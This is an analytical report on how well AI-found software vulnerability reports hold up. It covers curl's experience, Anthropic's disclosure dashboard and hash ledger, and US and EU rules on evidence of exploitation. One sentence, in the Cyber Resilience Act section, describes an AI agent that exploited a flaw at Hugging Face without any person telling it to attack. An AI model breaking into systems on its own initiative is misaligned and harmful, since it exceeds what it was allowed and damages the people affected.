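curl began paying rewards, or bounties, for vulnerability reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a website where organisations receive such reports. By January 2026 the vast majority of the AI-generated ones were nonsense, according to Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties*, and the maintainers lost a lot of time establishing this. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that payments would stop on 31 January.

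The project also left HackerOne, but returned about a month later because taking reports by email and GitHub had worked less well. It did not bring back the bounty. By April the worthless reports had practically disappeared. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* adds that more reports were arriving, and that a larger share turned out to be real vulnerabilities than in 2024.

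Stenberg thinks that better AI tools, rather than the end of the bounty, were the main cause of the improvement. He told Elektroniktidningen that countless other projects had seen the same change, and maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him. Ending the bounty may have helped at curl, but it can't explain an improvement in these other projects, which serve as a rough control group.

The maintainers then had too many good reports. They refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to recover, and since 26 October they have asked people to submit anything below HIGH severity as a public issue on GitHub. By then, all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

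In January, signs that a language model had written a report were good evidence that the report was worthless. By autumn all the reports had these signs, so maintainers could no longer use them to identify the worthless ones. A maintainer who still rejected AI-written reports on sight would have rejected the report of CVE-2026-92392.

### What Anthropic's dashboard counts

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) and Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026).

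| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

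A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produces, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic has engaged six security research firms, which reproduce each finding they receive, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. Other findings go directly to the maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers asked for every finding.

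Anthropic calls the 94.2% its "true positive rate", a term statisticians normally use for recall. The figure is actually precision, the share of reviewed findings that were confirmed (6,009 of 6,376).

The definition of a confirmed finding is also generous, because it includes bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker can normally reach the code. Anthropic says it relies on the firms' verdicts and learns only later what the maintainers think. The share of confirmed findings is a reasonable measure of how often the models describe real mistakes in code, but not of how often they find new vulnerabilities.

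The 94.2% figure also does not apply to most of the reports maintainers have received. Of the 5,087 sent by November, 63% had not gone through the firms' review and, according to the dashboard, may include false positives.

The word "disclosed" can mislead too. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post telling a security mailing list about the new page, quotes its count of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities across 281 projects. Anthropic had disclosed them only to the maintainers, privately. Help Net Security mistook 281 for the number of projects Anthropic had scanned, when it was the number that had received reports.

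The dashboard leaves out the partners' own software, in which they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by May. Anthropic gives no breakdown of that total, but it reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. It also reports the internet company Cloudflare's view that Mythos Preview raised fewer false positives than human testers. The Mozilla figure is more persuasive than Cloudflare's view, because a partner that spends its engineers' time fixing a flaw probably believes the flaw is real.

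### What the reviewed sample leaves open

The firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates by November, leaving 31,590 unreviewed. If all of those were false, the precision of the whole collection would be 16% (6,009 of 37,966). If all were true, only the 367 findings that the firms rejected would be wrong, and precision would be 99%.

About 94% of the reviewed findings were valid, but it isn't safe to assume the same rate for the unreviewed candidates, because the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic first sent them the findings that Claude had rated critical or high. In May, those made up about 92% of the reviewed findings but only 27% of all candidates.

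It isn't clear which way this biases the figure. Claude may give a high rating when it has a working attack, in which case low-rated candidates should be less reliable. But dramatic claims may be wrong more often than modest ones. In the May figures, 90.6% of the 1,752 reviewed findings rated high or critical were valid. Subtracting these from the full total leaves about 148 lower-rated findings, of which about 139 (94%) were valid. This is mildly reassuring, but the group is small and nobody has explained how Anthropic chose it.

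The firms could settle the question with little extra work by reviewing 300 candidates picked at random from the 31,590. The result would be within about six percentage points of the true figure, and 300 reviews is less than 5% of the number they have already done.

The severity of the findings is less certain than their validity. The firms reviewed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates rated high or critical and confirmed that severity for only 62.4% of them. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 and predicted nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This extrapolation is more reliable than one from serious findings to minor ones would be, because it stays within one severity group, 28% of which the firms had already reviewed.

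There is no comparable estimate of recall, though curl's experience shows why one would be useful. SecurityWeek explains that a third party ran Mythos Preview on curl's code in May, and the resulting report led to one confirmed vulnerability. The October release of curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Some of them may have entered the code after May, but a short list of findings from a model is weak evidence that little else is wrong.

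### Forty-five findings in curl

Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the May report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team reviewed them and found that one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives. The word "confirmed" in a model's report can evidently mean that only the model has checked the finding.

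At the end of October, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner. Early on 5 November, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one MEDIUM and 44 LOW. Each had its own report and a reproducer, and many had a suggested fix. The email also reported 23 ordinary bugs, which the team has not yet analysed.

The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all rated LOW. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

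Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported an earlier tally, in which the team had confirmed six after analysing 34. If that count was right, the maintainers changed their minds about at least one, so even verdicts treated as ground truth can change while people are still discussing them.

An 11% success rate looks terrible next to Anthropic's 94.2%, but most of the difference disappears when both figures use the same definition.

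| What counts as correct | Findings, of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The report describes a real problem | 41 | 91% |
| curl considers the problem a vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| curl also agrees with the scanner's severity rating | 4 | 9% |

The first row is the most comparable to Anthropic's figure, since the outside firms also count real bugs that the maintainers don't treat as vulnerabilities. With only 45 findings, 91% is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 97%. The curl verdicts therefore don't contradict Anthropic's 94.2%, but they show that a maintainer can learn little from that figure about how many findings are vulnerabilities.

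Severity explains more of the gap. Claude tends to rate findings too high. When a maintainer lowers a rating by one level, a HIGH finding is still a vulnerability, but a LOW one becomes just a bug. Most of the findings the firms reviewed started at the top of the scale, while curl's started at the bottom.

curl had also raised its own bar. The team now classes more unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, because AI systems try endless combinations of curl's options and find sequences that no real application would use. Earlier in 2026 about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. Some of the increase must come from the new standard and some from the scanner, and the published figures don't separate the two.

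OSS Scanner also sends its findings straight to the maintainers, so no human reviewers at a firm had removed the bad ones. But a firm using Anthropic's definition would probably have removed only the four findings that were not real problems, leaving curl with 41 reports, of which five (12%) were vulnerabilities. To do much better, the reviewer would need to know what curl considers a vulnerability.

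The maintainers have an interest in confirming fewer vulnerabilities. They are overloaded, a vulnerability makes much more work than a bug, and Stenberg writes that he personally aims to decline more of them. Anthropic would naturally prefer a higher count. Public scrutiny and appeals keep curl's decisions fair. All 45 findings and the team's decisions are public, so anyone can object to one. If curl refuses a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal, and another body can issue the number.

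The scanner's record at curl now includes one HIGH vulnerability in September and 40 findings in November that weren't vulnerabilities. Averaging these into a single grade would be a mistake. Tong reported the September flaw individually, with an excellent reproducer, while the November batch arrived by automated email. A maintainer might reasonably handle the first kind of report immediately and leave the second until they have time. Stenberg called the November findings high-quality reports that were "way too eager" to claim vulnerabilities, and wrote that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

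### VulnCheck's count of the fixes

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed Glasswing since its launch. Much of his analysis uses Anthropic's public ledger, which has one entry for each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

In his first check, in June, he found only 27 fixed vulnerabilities in the ledger, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. The one CVE in Anthropic's original announcement, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, was missing then but is on the dashboard now.

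In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421. He concluded the numbers didn't reconcile and suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger with too little review. Infosecurity Magazine reported his November count.

| Status in the ledger | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, details still secret | 2,096 | 4,866 |
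| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Total | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| *Patched, according to the dashboard* | *421* | *629* |

The two counts of fixes probably measure different things. Anthropic withholds the details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, generally 45 days after a patch, so that users can update before attackers learn about the flaw. Until then, a patched finding seems to stay listed as "reported" in the ledger. The totals support this, because 4,866 and 217 add up to 5,083, only four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087 reports. If so, about 412 of the 4,866 are already patched.

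The dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 between September and November, while Garrity found an increase of 15. His statement that fixes have "stalled" is true only of the fixes that outsiders can inspect.

But a 45-day delay doesn't fully explain the difference between the dashboard and the ledger. The dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, so the ledger should have listed most of them as fixed by 2 November. It listed only 217. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, some entries may have become duplicates, and Anthropic may be slow to update the ledger.

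Outsiders have to take the remaining 412 patches on trust. Anthropic wrote in May that when maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, it uses Claude to look for the patch. An unknown part of the 629 therefore depends on Claude's judgement. The number could be too low if Claude overlooks patches, or too high if it mistakes unrelated changes for fixes.

Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed findings. Patches are harder to produce, but a patch doesn't prove there was a vulnerability, since curl is also fixing the 36 ordinary bugs. And a report may be correct even if the flaw hasn't been patched. In May, some maintainers were asking Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

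Advisories are a worse measure because one finding can be counted more than once. The dashboard's total of 733 includes 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and a finding can have both. At least four findings on the November list have two CVE numbers each.

Garrity also questioned whether 94.2% could be right when the ledger held so many withdrawn and duplicate entries. Duplicates don't lower precision under Anthropic's definition, since a second report of a real bug still describes a real bug. Withdrawn entries may be mistakes, but Anthropic also withdraws a finding if somebody already knew about it, or if an edit to its details requires a new entry. Even if all 419 withdrawn entries were false findings that the firms had confirmed, precision would still be about 88%.

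Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity wants Anthropic to publish the inputs for CVSS, the standard scoring system for severity, so that others can see where the ratings diverge. That would help, although the curl project refuses to use CVSS. Claude's ratings also ran high in the firms' reviews and at curl, so a maintainer can at least correct for the bias.

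Several figures in the press account of Garrity's November analysis need correcting:

- It puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of all findings. They are 0.57% of the 37,966 candidates.
- It describes the 4,866 reported findings as almost 13% of 5,276 relevant ones. They are 92% of those, and 13% of all candidates.
- It counts 1,668 new duplicates since September, which is more than the 1,654 in the whole ledger.
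- It calls the 5,276 findings "validated", but they include thousands that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review.

### How the ledger of hashes works

In February 2026, before the ledger existed, Anthropic announced that it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities and named three. *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Joe Malcolm, who observed that none of the three seemed to have a CVE number and that two did not appear in releases. Three examples could not support the larger claim. Even if half of the 500 had been false, three picked at random would all have been real about one time in eight, and Anthropic chose these three itself.

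A company can't simply publish its unpatched findings, because attackers would use them. The ledger offers a way to commit to a claim now and reveal it later. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Anthropic writes the details of a finding in a file with a fixed format. They include the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm.
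2. It computes the file's fingerprint with a public formula, SHA-3-512. The result, called a hash, is 128 characters long. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.
3. It publishes the hash in the ledger.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the same formula on it and compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

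If the two match, Anthropic had written exactly that text by the time it published the hash. It could not have moved the flaw to another line after the maintainers objected, or lowered Claude's severity rating to match theirs, so outsiders can check how accurate the original ratings were.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the claim in the file is true. A false report has a hash too, so somebody still has to run the reproducer. The commitment date in the ledger is also weak evidence, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or published the hash. To show that Anthropic had a finding by 1 June, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger that someone outside the company saved by then. By September Garrity had seen only two bulk updates to the ledger, so these copies can't date most findings very precisely.

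Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. Otherwise, a dishonest company could commit to many guesses and delete the wrong ones. Readers can still count the withdrawn entries, which make up 419 of 7,349, or about 6%. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date, so they can't tell whether it withdrew a false claim or corrected a spelling mistake.

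The ledger is also only about a fifth as long as the list of 37,966 candidates. Anthropic leaves out findings it never plans to report, so even if every file were revealed, the ledger would not show how many candidates were wrong. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. The ledger partly answers that objection. He also disputed that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, which the ledger cannot settle because it covers only Anthropic's own models.

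### Proof-of-concept rules and duplicate reports

GitHub now requires people who report flaws in its own products to check AI-assisted findings before submitting them. Help Net Security reports that each submission must include a working proof of concept showing that an attacker could exploit the flaw and what harm would follow. GitHub closes reports on topics it has already ruled out, which can lower the sender's HackerOne reputation score.

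The rule moves the first two steps of verification from the company to the reporter. It should stop invented flaws, because GitHub can run the proof and see nothing happen. Exaggerated flaws are harder to stop. curl's 45 findings came with reproducers, but 40 weren't vulnerabilities. Requiring reporters to show concrete harm is therefore more useful than requiring working code. Stenberg notes that a reproducer used to take a reporter real effort and now takes "a prompt or two", so it no longer shows that a person has thought about the problem.

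Reports that are correct but not new are a separate burden. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May that the project's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row.

When two people report the same flaw, their agreement adds little if they used the same tool, as with two detectors that use the same list of bad domains. A model that misreads a piece of code once may well misread it again. A second report from someone who used an unrelated method is much stronger evidence. In either case, the maintainer would learn more by running the reproducer.

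Duplicates among Anthropic's own reports don't confirm a bug, since both entries come from the same company. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its dashboard totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates. Infosecurity Magazine reported in early October that nearly 5,000 unverified reports had been sent to maintainers, while the November dashboard counts 3,225. The drop is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger, so maintainers had probably already received most of those duplicates.

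If someone else has already found the same flaw, that can be excellent evidence that an AI's finding is real. Garrity found 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and the company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Those findings were almost certainly real, because somebody had already changed the code, but the reports were useless to the maintainers, who had nothing left to fix. Anthropic's definition counts such cases as true positives, which is a fair way to measure the model's accuracy but doesn't help estimate how much safer the software has become.

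The rate of duplicates can also indicate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, the total is about 100. The teams found 58 between them, so about 42 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. But the method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams use the same model, they might share 24 flaws instead of 12, and the estimate would fall to 50 when the true total is still 100. Many identical reports about Linux may therefore mean only that everyone is looking in the same places, not that few flaws remain.

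Torvalds warned that when someone finds a bug with AI tools, somebody else has probably found it too. The other finder may be an attacker. Maintainers traditionally keep a flaw secret under an embargo until a fix is ready. Tarreau argues that embargoes have become pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since anyone could publish the same flaw the next day. When a maintainer has already reproduced a flaw, a second report is a good reason to fix it sooner, though it adds no evidence that the flaw is real.

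## What evidence governments ask for

Government agencies and regulated companies have less freedom than the curl team to decide which reports to act on, because the law may give them only days or hours to patch a flaw or report an attack once they know about it. Where the American and European rules described here set a standard, it applies to the evidence for the particular claim. None of them sets a minimum accuracy for an AI system that warns of a flaw or attack.

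Several of the American schemes involve the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The oldest of these deals with indicators of compromise.

### How an indicator enters the US government's feed

Since 2016 CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free exchange in which federal agencies, companies and foreign partners send each other indicators by machine. An indicator goes through four steps:

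1. A member's software writes the indicator in STIX, a standard format for threat intelligence, and sends it to CISA's server, as CISA's *How Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Works* describes.
2. The server checks the format, and a program looks for personal information. If it finds any, a person reviews the submission.
3. CISA removes the sender's name, although a company can agree to let federal agencies see it.
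4. CISA adds an "opinion value" to the indicator and distributes it to the other members.

A program sets the opinion value by checking whether other information supports the indicator. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) bases the values on the half of the Admiralty code that grades information. For an indicator that the sender calls malicious, the program works down this list and stops at the first match.

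| Check | Grade | Opinion | Equivalent confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is on a list of known harmless items | Improbable | Strongly disagree | 10 |
| CISA or one of its sensors has observed it | Confirmed | Strongly agree | 90 |
| An analyst has already verified it | Probably true | Agree | 70 |
| Another source also lists it | Possibly true | Neutral | 50 |
| None of these | Doubtfully true | Disagree | 30 |

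Senders can also attach a confidence score of their own, from 0 to 100, but they don't have to.

Suppose a ministry submits portal-login.example, the invented domain from the threat report. CISA's sensors have never detected it and no analyst has verified it, but three public blocklists include it. The program would grade it "possibly true", with a neutral opinion. This seems about right, since all three lists may have copied it from the same Microsoft page. The program doesn't need to check whether they did, because a match with another list never raises the opinion above "neutral".

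CISA's scoring works less well for new attacks. If nobody else has seen a domain, CISA marks it "disagree". NATO would give such information a 6, "cannot be judged", but CISA's version of the scale has no equivalent grade. A member that discards every indicator marked "disagree" will therefore lose the first reports of new attacks along with the dubious reports.

The top grade may also be too easy to get. A sensor often detects a domain because somebody has configured it to look for that domain. If that setting came from the same faulty list as the indicator, an employee's harmless visit to the domain could wrongly count as confirmation of the indicator.

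CISA tells users of the framework to disregard the sender's reputation. It also removes senders' names, so members can't easily track how often each source has been right. An experienced analyst and an AI tool with 1% precision would get the same opinion value for the same domain. The scores are also not calibrated probabilities. "Confirmed" becomes 90 by definition, and the framework doesn't report how many indicators with that score turned out to be malicious.

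### What the Inspector General found

The department's internal watchdog has reviewed AIS several times. Defense One (2022) reported that the watchdog's 2022 review found most indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them. Some were not malicious. According to HSToday, CISA improved its list of known harmless items to keep them out of the feed.

The most recent review, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives yearly totals that include both indicators and defensive measures, such as detection rules.

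| Year | Items shared | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 105 |

Two members account for most of the swings in the total. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal participant that had shared about 9 million items left, and recovered after a private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024. That platform supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all members and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

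Even that comparison makes the exchange look better than it was, because the totals add the collections together. The platform's shares come to about 4.4 million items in each of the two collections. These are probably the same items, so the number of different indicators in 2024 may have been closer to 5 million than 10 million.

The platform passes on data from its own customers, so many organisations may have made the original observations. But if its software mislabels something, the error could affect a large part of the feed. Members who can't see which indicators came from the platform can't discount them as a group.

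The auditors examined 34 unclassified items from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that CISA had classified them correctly and shared them in time. They did not test whether the domains and files were malicious, so the review contains no estimate of precision. CISA officials cited the opinion value in response to complaints about quality, but nobody has published evidence that it separates good indicators from bad ones.

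There is also little evidence about whether AIS is useful. The auditors asked 135 members for their views, and only ten replied, all private organisations. Those ten found AIS useful, but members who had stopped following the feed were probably less likely to answer. CISA officials also reported that members found it harder to pick out the indicators relevant to their industry than to cope with the volume.

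CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 after concluding that any successes did not justify the cost in technology and staff.

### A sharing law with an expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which confusingly has the same initials as the agency, encourages companies to share indicators by protecting them from some legal liability. It was in force in early November 2026, but only until 11 December. Its recent history is untidy:

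- **30 September 2025.** The original ten-year term ends and the law lapses.
- **12 November 2025.** Congress revives it until 30 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted.
- **3 February 2026.** After another lapse of a few days, the president signs an extension to 30 September, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).
- **2 September 2026.** He signs a stopgap funding bill. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, gives the new expiry date as 11 December.

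The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing law to 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the bill would also define AI and address its use for cybersecurity, but does not mention an accuracy requirement. When the article appeared, the Senate had not begun to debate its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

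AIS does not automatically stop when the law lapses. CISA told the Inspector General in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to close the exchange, which costs about $1 million a month. But officials expected members to share less without the law. A cautious company lawyer would be especially likely to hold back an AI-written indicator that might be wrong.

### When a flaw counts as exploited

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update from the manufacturer.

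CISA's definition requires reliable evidence that somebody ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy machine that researchers set up to attract attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count, and neither does a proof of concept, even if it works.

A language model can therefore correctly report a flaw without supplying the evidence CISA needs. The reproducer for curl's CVE-2026-92392 showed the maintainers that the flaw was real, but not whether attackers were using it. Claude's discovery of thousands of flaws for Project Glasswing doesn't show whether attackers are using them either. That evidence has to come from someone who observes an attack, for example in a victim's logs or on a honeypot.

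An AI tool could still help find that evidence. If it searches a million web server logs and finds one that shows an attacker running commands, CISA can rely on that log because an analyst can check it herself. The tool's false-positive rate affects only how much of her time it wastes.

Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which CISA issued in November 2021, requires federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw in the catalogue by the date listed in its entry. The directive set a default deadline of two weeks for flaws with CVE numbers from 2021 or later and six months for older ones, and CISA can shorten either. An agency that can't fix a product in time must take it off its network. Companies don't have to follow the catalogue, but CISA urges them to use it.

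The agencies mostly take the evidence on trust, because an entry identifies the flaw and the deadline but usually not the victim or the log. This is easier to accept than an unexplained accusation against a country, because if CISA is wrong about the exploitation, the agency has only fixed a real flaw sooner than it needed to. Such a mistake does little harm, which is also a good reason to count failed attempts.

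A flaw's absence from the catalogue is much weaker evidence. Attackers may be exploiting an unlisted flaw unnoticed, so a team that patches only the listed ones repeats 3CX's mistake of taking an empty result to mean there was no threat.

### The EU's reporting clock

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies a similar test to manufacturers of most hardware and software that can connect to a network or another device. Under the Act, a flaw is "actively exploited" if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system" without the owner's permission. A failed attack on a honeypot could get a flaw listed in CISA's catalogue, but it probably would not meet this definition.

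Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that becomes aware of such a flaw in its product has had to send three reports:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | The exploited flaw and, where applicable, the EU countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | General information, "as available", about the product, the flaw, the exploit and any countermeasures |
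| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | The flaw's severity and impact, details of the fix, and any available information about the attacker |

The reports go through a shared platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on sale. Most of the act's other requirements start in December 2027. Manufacturers that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

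A flaw that researchers find through good-faith testing does not trigger the reporting deadline. A manufacturer that receives 45 AI-written reports in one morning has a lot to check, but these rules don't require it to report any of the flaws unless there is evidence of an attack.

The July attack on Hugging Face suggests a harder case. The act doesn't define "malicious actor", so it's unclear how a manufacturer should treat a flaw that an AI agent exploited without any person telling it to attack. Reporting it would be safest, since the break-in does the same damage whatever the agent's purpose.

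### An AI alert at a router company

In an invented case, a company sells routers to small businesses. An AI tool reads the crash reports that the routers send back.

- **Monday, 09:00.** The tool raises an alert that somebody is exploiting an unknown flaw in the routers' login page, with a stated confidence of 92%. Fourteen routers at one customer have crashed after receiving the same odd request.
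- **Monday, 11:30.** An analyst reads the crash reports. They fit an attack, but they also fit a faulty program on the customer's own network.
- **Monday, 16:00.** Engineers send the request to a test router and gain control of it. The flaw is real.
- **Tuesday, 10:00.** The customer sends a log from one router. It shows a command that downloaded malware, and the customer confirms that nobody there was running a test.

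The reporting period starts no later than Tuesday at 10:00, because by then the company has evidence of a flaw, an attacker and a break-in without permission. On that reading, the early warning is due by Wednesday at 10:00 and the notification by Friday at 10:00. If the company releases a fix the following Monday, the final report is due 14 days later.

A regulator might argue for an earlier start. The act doesn't define "becoming aware", but data protection authorities have dealt with the same question under the EU's 72-hour rule for reporting personal data breaches. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, an organisation is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a breach has occurred. It can investigate briefly first, if it starts promptly. If regulators read the new act the same way, the router company could take Monday to investigate but could not leave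 the alert unread until Friday.

Some more invented numbers show why it is debatable whether the evidence is sufficient by Monday afternoon. Suppose 5% of the tool's earlier alerts of this kind turned out to be attacks, whatever confidence it stated. The odds of an attack at 09:00 are then 1 to 19. Suppose also that engineers can reproduce the flaw after 80% of real attacks and 4% of false alarms. When they reproduce it on Monday afternoon, the odds are multiplied by 20 and the probability of an attack rises to about 51%, which is not yet a reasonable degree of certainty. The customer's log removes most of the remaining doubt.

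If the company had checked hundreds of these alerts and found that 98% were attacks, the alert itself might count as reliable evidence, and the clock could start at 09:00 on Monday. This gives companies a reason not to measure their tool's precision, because a company that has never done so can more easily claim that an alert was uninformative. Regulators should be sceptical of that claim if the company also lets the tool disconnect customers' routers without human approval.

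Much can remain uncertain after the reporting period begins. The notification needs only the general information available at the time, and the company has to name the attacker only if it has information about one. For severe incidents, the early warning covers whether the company suspects a malicious act, and the final report gives the likely cause. The main thing the company must settle is whether exploitation occurred, because the duty to report depends on it.

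If the company wants help on Monday afternoon, it can ask before it is certain. The act also allows voluntary reports about flaws, threats and near misses, and sending one does not increase the sender's liability. The company could report that its engineers had reproduced a flaw, that 14 routers had crashed, and that nobody yet knew whether an attacker was responsible. These details would be more useful to the response team than the tool's 92% figure.

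The United States is preparing a comparable deadline for organisations that suffer attacks. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected start date. Companies in critical industries would have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they "reasonably believe" it has occurred. A company may reasonably believe this before it has a log that would convince anyone else, so the American deadline could start running somewhat earlier. But an unverified alert from a tool that is usually wrong would hardly justify such a belief.

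### The AI Act's treatment of security tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets accuracy requirements for high-risk AI systems, but these probably don't apply to most security tools. High-risk systems include AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, part of the act's explanatory introduction, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity don't qualify as safety components. It gives a water pressure monitor as an example of one that does.

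A language model that triages alerts at a water company is therefore not high-risk just because the company supplies water. But because of the word "solely", the exclusion no longer clearly applies if the same system also shuts down pumps when the pressure looks dangerous. A recital helps courts interpret the law but can't override its articles.

The exclusion doesn't extend to the other high-risk categories. A tool that looks for disloyal employees may count as high-risk because it monitors and evaluates people's behaviour at work. Another category covers AI that helps the police evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. If a police force used a language model to judge whether a hacking victim's logs were genuine, the model could fall into that category. A company's SOC might use the same model for similar work without the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

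Once the act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state in the instructions what that level is and how they measured it. They will also have to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that they chose in advance. The act sets no numerical values for accuracy or for these thresholds. A provider that chose a threshold of 80% would have to defend it as suitable for the system's purpose, which might be easy for a tool that sorts a queue but hard for one that helps to convict people.

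High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it, and the provider has to help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Organisations that use the system generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements would be sensible for a triage model that closes alerts on its own, but most such models don't have to meet them.

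The Cyber Resilience Act classes antivirus programs, intrusion detection systems and similar products as important and will subject them to stricter assessment than ordinary software. This does not fill the gap, because the assessment concerns whether attackers can break into the product, and a secure intrusion detector may still miss many attacks.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for AI-found flaws

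The US government created Gold Eagle to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate the fixes, including for flaws that AI systems find. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon.

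The executive order tasks the clearinghouse with validating the flaws as well as finding them, according to the law firm Steptoe. The order names six senior officials as members, including the Treasury secretary and the director of the National Security Agency. The government has not made public who will run reproducers for them.

The method is equally unclear. The White House announced that Gold Eagle had begun to "coordinate scanning verifications", which could mean that a second team scans the same code to see whether the flaw turns up again. If that team uses the same model, finding the flaw again adds little evidence, as with the duplicate Linux reports. The curl team's procedure, which starts with running the reproducer, would be far better.

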